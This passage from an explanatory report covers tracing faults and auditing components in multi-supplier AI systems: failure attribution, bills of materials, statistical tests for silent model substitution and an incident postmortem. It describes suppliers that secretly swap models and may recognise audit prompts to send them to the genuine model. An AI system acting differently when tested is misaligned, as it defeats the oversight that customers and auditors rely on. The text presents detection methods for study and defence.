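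O'Loughlin also explains the failures differently. The comparison projects involved dozens of models that differed in many ways, and no single scientist knew how even one had been built. When Pitari and colleagues compared only four models in 2014, and described each in depth, they could explain why one gave different results for ozone, which was because it left out chemical reactions on the surface of airborne particles. If O'Loughlin is right, the obstacle was partly that knowledge was scattered among teams, which is easier to fix than tangled code. The examples show that tracing errors is possible, but it may still be "extremely difficult", since one of them took almost 300 runs by people who had access to the whole model.

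A more recent case supports both sides. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference abstract, concerns climate models that gave implausible values for how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Scientists swapped parts one at a time and traced the problem, with some confidence, to more realistic clouds. One possible reason an improvement caused the problem is that errors elsewhere in the models had been compensating for flaws in the old clouds.

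### Why learned components have no specifications

In ordinary software, engineers trace faults using specifications, which determine whether an output is correct for any given input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a tax program with three components, which compute income, compute deductions and write the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income component, since the deductions component handled its input correctly. Fixing the income component can expose other bugs, but they were already there.

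Learned components do not allow this reasoning. Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down a rule for what they want, such as a good answer to a customer. Instead, they measure how often the component does well on a set of examples and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. If B's version is right on 95% of B's test questions, nobody can tell from that figure whether a particular answer is a fault, or what will happen when the passages change.

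Kästner and colleagues regard this as an old problem that has become worse. Since the 1990s, software engineers have studied *feature interaction*, in which features that work separately clash when combined. The standard example is a telephone line with both call forwarding and call waiting, which compete to handle the same incoming call when the line is busy. In another example, one blog add-on replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather code. Each add-on works as its developer intended, but neither developer could have checked every combination of add-ons, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of add-ons.

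Engineers cope by testing the assembled system, limiting what each part can touch, and choosing a default for unforeseen conflicts. For example, when several components of a self-driving car suggest different speeds, the car can take the lowest. E could similarly send each question to both models and show any warning that appears in either answer. That would have kept the ibuprofen warning even if nobody knew about C's passages, but it would require a second model call and probably produce some needless warnings.

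Kästner and colleagues conclude that imperfect modularity is acceptable if designers expect interactions. The history of telephones and blogs supports this conclusion, but Kästner and colleagues also identify a difference that weakens the comparison. When two ordinary programs clash, their developers can usually work out a specification afterwards and use it to decide which one to change, but this may not be possible for B and C.

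### Repairing a captioning system part by part

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) measured how entanglement affects repairs in a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed the words that seemed to fit the image, with a score for each. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned the words into 500 likely sentences. A ranker then compared the sentences with the image and picked one.

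For one photograph, the system produced a caption about a blender sitting on top of a cake, although there was no blender. Blaming any one component would have been arbitrary. The detector had listed a blender with a low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score.

Nushi and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if each component were better. They paid online workers to correct a component's output by hand, ran the remaining components on the corrected output, and had other workers judge the captions. The first group added and removed words in the detector's output, threw out the language model's clumsy or nonsensical sentences, and chose the best of the ranker's top ten captions. The test covered 1,000 images, and the full set of corrections cost $1,850.

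| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The detector did not matter most, although the system's designers had expected it to. Some corrections also made captions worse. For an image of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly reported. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so the new caption attributed the glasses to a person who was not in the image. Correcting only the detector's verbs slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%.

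The averages are less alarming than the examples. The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 gained by correcting everything, so their sum would have nearly predicted the total. But measuring each gain required running the whole system with one part corrected, not just testing components alone. The method also needs output that people can read and correct, so it would work on C's passages but not on the vectors behind them.

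### Better parts that make the whole worse

In the captioning system, retraining the later components to suit the corrections might have prevented the harm. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining is not always enough. Suppose an upstream model u feeds a downstream model w. A team replaces u with u′, which does better on u's own test, and retrains w by the same method to get w′. If w′ does worse than w on w's own test, the change is a *self-defeating improvement*.

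To find out how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into three parts. Let L be the average loss on the downstream task, where lower is better, and let w∘u mean that w works from u's output. Let w* be the best possible solution to the task, w† the best one that must work from u's output, and w†_H the best of the kind of model that the downstream team can train. Then:

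L(w∘u) − L(w*) = [L(w†∘u) − L(w*)] + [L(w†_H∘u) − L(w†∘u)] + [L(w∘u) − L(w†_H∘u)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. If the left side grows after an update, at least one bracket must have grown.

- The first bracket is the **upstream error**, the loss from having to rely on u. It can grow when u's test rewards something the downstream task does not need. For example, a model may get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which ruins it for a downstream model that has to identify breeds.
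- The second is the **downstream approximation error**, which arises when w is too simple a kind of model. Suppose u places points on a plane and w separates them into two classes with a straight line. The points from u′ may be more accurate and yet need a curved boundary, which w cannot draw.
- The third is the **downstream estimation error**, which comes from limited training data. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, w can draw the right curve, but after the update the curve is more complicated and six training examples are too few to find it.

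C's shorter passages fit the first description, because C measures the precision of its searches, not whether they return a dose together with its warning. Retraining B's version on the same examples would not restore the warning.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model takes a pair of images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the images. Nearby points shift more, so disparity gives distance. A fixed program converts these disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which a second model detects cars and a third detects pedestrians.

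The old model, u, learned by minimising errors in distance, and the new one, u′, by minimising errors in disparity. On a test of disparity, u′ had a lower average error than u (1.21 against 1.28). Wu and colleagues then trained two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each model. The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more real objects and makes fewer false detections. The pedestrian tests included only people within 20 metres.

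| What the detector learned to find | Point-RCNN with u | Point-RCNN with u′ | Frustum PointNet with u | Frustum PointNet with u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians at any distance | 34.42 | 27.64 | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Car detection got worse with both designs, probably because upstream error increased. u′ was more accurate within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but less accurate beyond 40 metres (1.20 against 1.12), and most cars are relatively far away. The drops in car detection are only about one point, small enough that chance variation in training could matter, but both designs also did worse when scored from a bird's-eye view.

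Pedestrian detection is more puzzling, because the test used only nearby people, for whom u′ was more accurate than u. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points with u′. Frustum PointNet's score stayed about the same in three dimensions and fell from 50.49 to 48.29 in the bird's-eye view. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors were also learning from distant pedestrians, whose shapes u′ had blurred. When they removed those pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with u′ than with u. Even so, Point-RCNN's score with u′ was then 34.20, about the same as the 34.42 it had reached with u and all the training data.

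Wu and colleagues needed access to the training data of both the upstream and downstream models to work this out. If separate firms had supplied the models, the upstream firm would have reported a better disparity score, while the downstream firm would have seen its detector get worse for no apparent reason.

### Two filters that make the same mistakes

When a downstream model relies on two upstream models, u and v, Wu and colleagues separate out a further part of the upstream error. This **upstream compatibility error** measures how much worse v is than the best possible model to pair with u. Replacing u can change which model would be best, so v can become a poor match even if it is unchanged.

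Suppose E runs two dose filters, u and v, and blocks an answer if either one flags it. Neither ever flags a safe answer. E tests them on 1,000 answers that contain an overdose:

1. Filter u catches 800 and misses 200. Filter v catches 900 and misses 100.
2. Their mistakes are unrelated, so v misses about a tenth of the 200 that u misses. Both miss 20, and E blocks 980.
3. The supplier of u replaces it with u′, which catches 900. Taken alone, it is clearly better.
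4. But u′ misses exactly the same 100 answers as v, as might happen if both now used the same base model. E blocks only 900.

The number of overdoses that reach customers has risen from 20 to 100. Retraining the rule that combines the filters would not help, because the filters now always agree. When neither filter flags an answer, the rule cannot distinguish the 100 overdoses from safe answers.

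E is worse off as soon as u′ and v miss more than 20 of the same answers, even if the overlap is only partial. The suppliers' separate accuracy figures, even if reported honestly, don't show how many misses the filters share. To find out, E has to run both filters on the same answers and count the ones that both miss, which it can do without seeing inside either filter.

### Tracing faults in today's language-model pipelines

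Language-model components mostly exchange text, which people and other models can read, so E's logs are more useful than a log of disparity maps would be. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for someone in roughly E's position. The tool reads the record of each call that a retrieval pipeline makes to an outside service and identifies the stage that made the call, such as rewriting the question, searching or writing the answer. It then uses rules, similarity measures and a small language model to judge whether each stage was faulty. It doesn't need the suppliers' code or a list of correct answers, and analysing a run costs about half a cent.

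Naveed and colleagues tested the tool on five open-source pipelines. In 1,500 ordinary runs, its F1 score was 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flagged stages that were faulty with the share of faulty stages that the tool flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Two general coding agents given the same logs, Claude Code and Codex, scored 0.58 and 0.52 and missed more than half of the faulty stages. On faults the researchers planted, the tool scored 0.84 and the agents 0.80 and 0.82. When a planted fault took effect, the tool flagged the right stage 90% of the time. Planted faults seem easier to find than natural ones, especially for the agents, so a tool tested only on planted faults may perform worse in real use.

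The study also shows how often one component makes up for a fault in another. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the ordinary runs, and more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks what GDPR stands for. The search misses the right document, but the model answers correctly from its training. E would count that as a success, but the same search would lead to a failure if E switched to a model that had not learned the answer.

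Tracing is harder in agentic systems, where a model reads the results of one search before deciding what to search for next. An early mistake then changes all the later questions, which brings back some of the continuous interaction found in climate models. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted a fault at a known search, let the system carry on, and asked several methods to name the search where the trouble began. In one experiment, they changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant document at the second search. Among the 51 runs that then failed, the methods had these success rates:

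- A language model that read the record of the run named the right search in 49% of cases.
- A method that redid one search correctly and kept the others fixed was right in 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.
- A method that redid one search and let the system continue afresh from there was right in 14%.

These methods were all given the correct final answer, which E would not have for a live question. But the language models were small (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), and stronger models may do better. High scores can also be misleading. One method found 91% of obvious faults at the first search and none at the second or third, because it attributed 96% of all failures to the first search.

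E may not need to know the exact step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that naming the faulty agent is much easier than naming the faulty step for every method it compares. If each agent came from a different supplier, E would need only the agent's name to know which supplier to call.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several reasonable explanations, each pointing to a different step. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) addresses this by specifying what each component should do. It attributes a failure to the search tool if a sensible query returns irrelevant or incomplete evidence, and to the component that wrote the query if the query itself was bad. Rules like these serve as makeshift specifications for learned components, which otherwise lack them.

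Under that rule, C is to blame for the missing warning, because the customer's question was sensible and the evidence was incomplete. C can object that it delivered the five relevant passages it promised. Logs can't show who is right, but E and C could have avoided the dispute by agreeing in advance whether a search that finds the dose must also return the warnings that go with it.

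## What one builder can learn about another builder's component

To ask for that agreement, E would have needed to know that C's passages were short and that B's version ignores anything outside them. With any supplier's component, E may want to know what it does, how the supplier made it, and which version is running now, and each of these requires different evidence. E can learn a lot about what B's version does by sending it questions, but the answers won't show which examples B trained it on. E's test results from March are of little use in June if A's servers have since switched to a different version.

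E cannot infer from a product's behaviour which upstream components and training steps produced it, because different combinations can lead to the same behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues call a supply chain non-modular when more than one combination could have produced the finished product.

### Blind spots, and changes E cannot undo

If B wrote its training examples from C's leaflets, E would not know. Hopkins and colleagues call this a hidden interaction because it is between ancestors more than *m* arrows back, where *m* is the number of arrows back the firm can see (one, for E). If one of those leaflets gives the wrong maximum dose, C's tool will return the wrong dose and B's version will repeat it confidently. E might mistake the match for independent confirmation.

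E can remove this blind spot by asking B where its examples came from, but a longer chain probably contains more interactions that E would not know to ask about.

Dispersed control, which leaves E unable to undo its suppliers' changes, is a separate problem from not knowing about them. If A announced a new base model a month ahead, E would know about the change but still couldn't get the old model back. By contrast, E did not know about C's short passages, but once it found out, it could have asked for ten passages instead of five, if C's tool allowed that.

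The formal definition is strict because it depends on whether the firm can match its product's old behaviour exactly. By that standard, almost anyone who builds on another company's model has dispersed control. E only needs to restore the properties it vouches for. If A's new model more often gives doses that are too high, E's output filter may still catch enough of those answers to keep the claim about doses true.

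### Explanations that pass from firm to firm

Hopkins and colleagues also studied what happens when firms try to overcome their blind spots by explaining their components to one another. In their example, an employer must explain why its hiring software rejected an applicant. The software relies on one supplier's score of candidate quality, which relies on another supplier's tool for extracting text from CVs. No firm can probe the models upstream of its own, so each takes its supplier's explanation, combines it with an explanation of its own model, and passes the result on.

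The explanations are *local* and *linear*. Each is a matrix (a table of numbers) that best predicts how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly from a given starting point. Suppose one more year of experience raises an applicant's quality score by 2 points, and each point of quality raises the hiring score by 0.5. Using the chain rule from calculus, the employer multiplies the two and concludes that another year of experience raises the hiring score by 1 point.

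Firms have to estimate these numbers. A common method, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered inputs and fits a straight line to the outputs, so the estimates have some error. If the first firm estimates 2.4 instead of 2 and the second estimates 0.6 instead of 0.5, each estimate is 20% too high, but their product, 1.44, is 44% too high.

The theorem extends this to a chain of *d* products, numbered from 1 at the customer's end to *d* at the far upstream end. Let e₁ be the expected squared error in the explanation that reaches the customer, and e_d the expected squared error in the first supplier's own explanation. Then:

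e₁ ≤ C₃^(d−1) · e_d + C₄ · (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2))

The proof gives the constants as C₃ = C₁ + nσ² and C₄ = C₂nσ²:

- C₁ is a ceiling on how strongly any one product can amplify a change in its input, squared.
- C₂ is a ceiling on the squared size of the true explanation.
- σ² is the variance of each number in a firm's estimation error, and n is a dimension of the error matrix.

As an invented example, let e_d = 0.1, C₂ = 1 and nσ² = 0.2. The table shows the bound on e₁ when every product can pass changes on at full strength (C₁ = 1, so C₃ = 1.2) and when every product at least halves the squared size of the changes (C₁ = 0.5, so C₃ = 0.7).

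| Products in the chain | Bound when C₃ = 1.2 | Bound when C₃ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 4.68 | 0.64 |

In the middle column, the bound for five products is larger than the true explanation can be. In the last column, the bound never passes 0.67, so the bound grows exponentially only if C₃ is greater than 1. Even in that column, the errors can be much larger than the true explanation, because the explanation can shrink with each product. If each product halves the squared effect of a change, the squared size of a true explanation that starts at 1 falls to about 0.06 by the fifth product.

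Hopkins and colleagues then simulated chains of small three-layer neural networks, including branching chains where each product has several parents. They varied the depth and the number of parents, and ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each. For every input, they compared the explanation passed down the chain with an *end-to-end* explanation, which LIME produced with access to the whole system. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains got longer and wider. An applicant who followed the passed-on explanation would also have had to change more about their application to reverse the decision than one who followed the end-to-end explanation.

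The simulation used artificial inputs with 12 numerical features, and the researchers say the result does not depend on how well the networks predict. It is therefore a fair check of the arithmetic but weak evidence about how large the errors are in commercial products.

The theorem's assumptions also fit E's service poorly. The theorem requires every product to respond smoothly to small changes, but D's router jumps from "A" to "B", and C's tool either returns a passage or leaves it out. When the kidney warning is ranked seventh, slightly changing the question probably does not affect the answer, so a local explanation would give the warning's ranking no weight. The theorem also assumes that each firm's errors average out to zero and are independent of everything upstream. A supplier that wants its component to look harmless may err in the same direction every time, which the theorem does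 not cover.

An integrator could avoid the problem by querying the finished system itself. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but assume that firms would do so only when they had to, because LIME typically needs hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation and the cost could rise by several orders of magnitude. This may be affordable for E. If an answer costs one cent and an explanation takes 1,000 altered questions, E would pay $10 per explanation, or $500 to explain 50 complaints and $1 million to explain 100,000 answers. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on passed-on explanations for the few answers that matter most, but E may still be able to explain those answers by querying the system itself.

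E can discover that "lisinopril" changed the answer by removing words from the customer's question. It would still need its suppliers' help to learn whether the change came from D's routing, C's search or B's training.

### What suppliers write down about a component

E mostly has to rely on the supplier's own documents to find out how a component was made. The main two are the model card and the bill of materials, which the hospital in Sheh and Geappen's example should ask for. The card is mostly prose, while the bill of materials records a model's origins in fixed fields that software can read, such as name, version, licence, training datasets and links to source code. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing the parts of ordinary software, have begun to add such fields for AI.

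The security organisation OWASP publishes a free tool that builds a bill of materials from a model's public page and scores it out of 100. The scoring shows what the tool's designers think a good bill of materials contains. It gives up to 20 points each for the fields that make the file valid, for general metadata and for the model's basic identity. The content of the model card, including limitations and ethical considerations, earns up to 30 points, and links to outside sources earn up to 10. A bill loses a further 10% or 20% if several critical fields are empty.

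Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran this tool on 97,940 models from the public site Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Every record had all the fields required for a valid file, but the records earned on average less than a fifth of the marks for model-card content. The table shows how often some fields were filled, and what E might learn from them if B published such a record.

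| Field | What E could learn about B's version | Records with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Whether a pharmacy may use it commercially | 73.1% |
| Link to source code | Who changed what, and when | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | Whether B's examples came from C's leaflets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | How B ran the fine-tuning | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | That it leaves out risks its passages omit | 16.7% |
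| Safety-risk assessment | Whether B looked for missing warnings | 9.8% |
| Intended use | Whether B meant it for the public or for pharmacists | 0% |

The fields that would have helped E with the missing warning are among those least often filled in. Nearly every record did have a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that was more than placeholder text.

The zeros need more caution, because the tool probably failed to extract the information. It seems unlikely that none of these models has a page that mentions its intended use. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's methods may affect which fields appear. So the survey measures what E would get from automatic records alone, and probably understates what a patient person could find by reading the pages.

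A model that is well documented in one respect is also more likely to be well documented in others. Technical limitations were documented for 49% of models that had both a research paper and training datasets listed, compared with 7% of models that had neither. If B's record leaves out its datasets, E should expect other gaps.

The survey covers only models that anyone can download. A and B sell access to private models, so E could be worse off, because there is no public page to search, or better off, because a paying customer can require a full record in the contract. Even a full record of B's version would omit C's passage length, which is a setting in another firm's search tool. To cover the missing warning, E would need a record of the whole service, including its settings, and would have to update it whenever a supplier changed a setting.

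### Checking which model is answering

Documents and test results apply to a particular version of a model. E requests each model by name through an API, a connection that takes in text and returns text, but the name doesn't prove which version is running. Under the same name, a supplier might replace the model or *quantize* it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save money.

Gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one API, add to the uncertainty. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways and found cases of silent model substitution, poor recall of earlier parts of a conversation, and bills that didn't match the published prices. They also looked for silent truncation, where a gateway cuts part of a long prompt without telling the customer.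 If a gateway cut some of C's passages, E would lose warnings again, and nothing in E's own code would show why. E has limited this risk by having D's router return only a label and sending the prompt from its own code.

Several research groups have designed statistical tests for customers in this position. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from the hypothesis that the API and a trusted reference copy give the same answers with the same probabilities. The test then goes as follows:

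1. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from the reference copy. In the main simulations, this meant 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
3. The tester takes the average count among pairs of reference answers, adds the average among pairs of API answers, and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. If two reference answers match in 6 places on average, two API answers in 6, and a mixed pair in 4, the result is 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. For identical models it should be close to zero.
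4. To see whether 4 is more than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result that large, the tester rejects the hypothesis.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text, though it detected the mildest form of quantization much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

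E has no reference copy of A's model, because A keeps the weights private. E can save answers on the day it approves the service and compare later answers with them. That would show whether A's model had changed since approval, but not whether it was the advertised model at approval.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to watch for changes. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Normally, a model set to its least random mode gives the same first token every time, even after a small change to its weights. When two tokens are nearly tied, the smallest change can alter which one the model gives. To find such prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. Later, the tester sends them again and checks whether the mix of answers has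 changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried this method on 131 endpoints, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the output text.

Because of this sensitivity, an alarm may have nothing to do with doses or warnings, since new graphics chips or a different software library can also change a model's output. E should treat an alarm as a reason to rerun its own pharmacy questions.

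For D's router, which returns no prose, E could adapt the test in *AgentProv* (2026). That test identifies a model by its choice of tools, measuring the distance between how often each tool is chosen in a reference sample and in a suspect one. E could send D the same few hundred questions every week and compare the shares of "A" and "B" labels. This would let E notice a new routing rule even if D never mentioned it.

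### Suppliers who replace only some answers

To save money without getting caught, a supplier could send only some questions to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers this possibility and warns that a supplier may also recognise test prompts and route them to the genuine model. It therefore proposes using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The test takes one answer per prompt from the API and ranks it among many answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model. If the API is using the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

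Detection is harder because honest suppliers choose different levels of randomness, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own standing instructions, usually without publishing any of this. A test that treats one configuration as the only honest one will wrongly flag honest suppliers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore set the alarm threshold to cover 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With that threshold and 200 requests, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and by the rank-test team never caught a supplier who replaced 10% of short answers.

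Their own method scores how unlikely each answer is under a trusted copy of the advertised model. It first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, as a change in randomness would, and then counts the individual answers that still look unusual. On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the false alarm rate never exceeded 7%.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which is what E would get if A or a gateway kept using an old version. The table shows how often the method detected one copy of that older release, for answers of ordinary length.

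| Share of answers replaced | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| 25% | 82% | 98% | 100% |

The method caught a second copy of the same older release, from the developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Most other substitutes were much easier to detect. Across all 16 combinations that Mei and colleagues tried, the median detection rate was 99% with 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced.

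The false-alarm rate depends on which configurations the test counts as honest. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so E could use it on an open model but not on A's.

### The right model with the wrong answers

Even with a perfect identity test, E would not know whether the answers are good. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They tested eight models on each service, using a fingerprinting tool to guess each model's identity from its answers to chosen questions. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the result did not match the advertised model.

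For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the tool identified the right model on all three services. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official version scored 84% and the resold versions about 37%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. If E had bought from one of these services and checked only the model's identity, it would have approved a component that got most of the exam questions wrong.

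The reverse also happened when one service sold a model as GPT-4o mini that the tool identified as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues tested the genuine versions of both. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 45% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 43%, so a customer who checked only that benchmark could have missed the switch. On competition mathematics, they scored 14% and 3%.

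Zhang and colleagues checked the tests' reliability on six endpoints of their own, three that served what they claimed to and three that served a substitute. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. The test by Gao and colleagues had a similar rate of false alarms but missed 19% of substitutes. With error rates this low, the 11 failures out of 24 are unlikely to be mostly mistakes, although three kinds of substitution are a small sample.

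E therefore needs to check a model's identity and run its own pharmacy questions. The results of both checks can become out of date, because a service that passes can switch models an hour later, as Zhang and colleagues also point out.

### Signatures

Cryptographic signatures give firmer evidence than statistics, but they establish less. Suppose B sends E an adapter file. B's software computes a *hash* of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if any number in the file did, and signs the hash with a secret key that only B has. E computes the hash of the file it received and uses B's public key to check the signature against that hash. If they match, E has exactly the file that B signed.

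C could sign each edition of its leaflets in the same way. Suppliers can sign documents too. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials while a model is training, with hashes of the model and its datasets. E could use the signature to check whether someone had later altered the record. But a signature doesn't make the contents informative, since a supplier can sign a record that contains only placeholders.

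The larger difficulty is that E never receives B's adapter, which runs on A's servers. A can sign a statement that version 7 is running, but E can check only that A signed it, not that it is true. Special hardware can partly solve this by measuring what a server has loaded and signing the result with a key built into the chip. E must then trust the chip's maker and whoever connects that chip to the answers E receives.

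Another approach is to rerun the calculation. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare overall patterns in the answers with checks that use a shared seed. If A disclosed the seed, an auditor with a copy of the model could regenerate the answer and compare it with what E received, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. One answer could then count as evidence, whereas a statistical test needs hundreds. But this would require A's cooperation and access to weights that A has so far kept private.

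### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, customers of Anthropic began to complain that its Claude models were giving worse answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, and says it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much worse, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.
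- On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens look likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.
- Also in late August, new code exposed an old bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

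The compiler bug is a good example of entanglement. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, not knowing that it had also been hiding the deeper compiler bug. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

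Anthropic gives several reasons why it took weeks to find the faults. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to customers' conversations, especially unreported ones, so they often could not examine the bad answers.

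Customers had those answers but could not have traced the cause. Only Anthropic could see which server had handled a request, what had changed on 29 August, and how the compiler treated a calculation. Customers learned the technical causes on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began, when Anthropic's status notice for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), linked to the full account.

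E would probably have done no better with the tests above. At a rate of 0.8%, fewer than two of 200 test requests would go to the wrong servers, and the method by Mei and colleagues caught only 19% of cases even when 5% of the answers came from an older release. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky": a customer's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as before. A tester whose first request went to the right server could therefore have kept getting good answers while other customers repeatedly got bad ones. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

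Signatures on the weights would not have helped much either, since Anthropic traced the trouble to routing, server settings and a compiler, which such signatures don't cover. The company's remedies include more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. It also says customers' reports of specific changes helped it isolate the faults. If A had a similar problem, E's log could give A's engineers the dated examples they lacked, each with a question, the passages that went with it and the bad answer, provided E's customers had agreed to let E share them.

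## Which properties survive when parts are joined

Suppose each supplier has tested its component honestly and the versions it tested are the ones now running, which is all E could reasonably ask for. Whether E can then conclude anything about the whole service depends on the property.

A property is **compositional** if the whole must have it whenever every part has it and the parts are joined by a stated rule. Write X ⊕ Y for the system that results from joining X and Y by that rule. Property P is compositional under ⊕ if, for all components X and Y:

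P(X) and P(Y) together imply P(X ⊕ Y)

Some properties can be expressed as numbers that combine by a formula. If each of four components answers within half a second, and E's code calls each of them once in turn, the calls take at most two seconds. The formula depends on how the components are joined. If the output filter can send an answer back for another attempt, the calls can take longer than two seconds, even though no component has become slower.

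Other properties can vanish when parts are joined, as the ibuprofen warning did. Properties can also appear. For example, A's model may sometimes give too high a dose, but a good dose filter placed after it stops every such answer from reaching a customer. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) shows that security properties can also emerge in this way.

### Privacy losses that add up

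Differential privacy survives when parts are joined, but the guarantee weakens by a known amount. Suppose E, C and D add random noise to statistics about customers' questions so that they can publish them without revealing whether any particular person used the service. A publishing method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

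*Composition Basics* (Steinke, 2022) explains the basic composition theorem, under which the ε values of separate publications add up. The table gives an invented example.

| Publication | ε | Largest factor (e^ε) |
|---|---|---|
| C: searches per leaflet | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| D: questions sent to each model | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| E: questions per hour | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| All three | 1.0 | 2.72 |

A set of three reports that has a 1% probability of appearing without Ana's record has at most a 2.72% probability with it. The noise in each report is independent, so the probability of seeing all three is the product of their separate probabilities. The largest factors by which Ana's record can change those probabilities therefore multiply too, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents.

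This lets E treat privacy as a budget. If it sets a total of ε = 1, it can divide that among the firms, but every extra statistic makes the others less accurate. With the standard method, the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if that count uses the whole budget, and about 14 if ten counts share the budget equally.

Steinke shows that no smaller total is possible in general, because for some data and some outputs the sum is exact. But those outputs are rare. In Steinke's example with k counts, they require every one of the k noise values to be positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2^k. Anyone willing to accept a small probability δ that the limit fails can use the advanced composition theorem instead:

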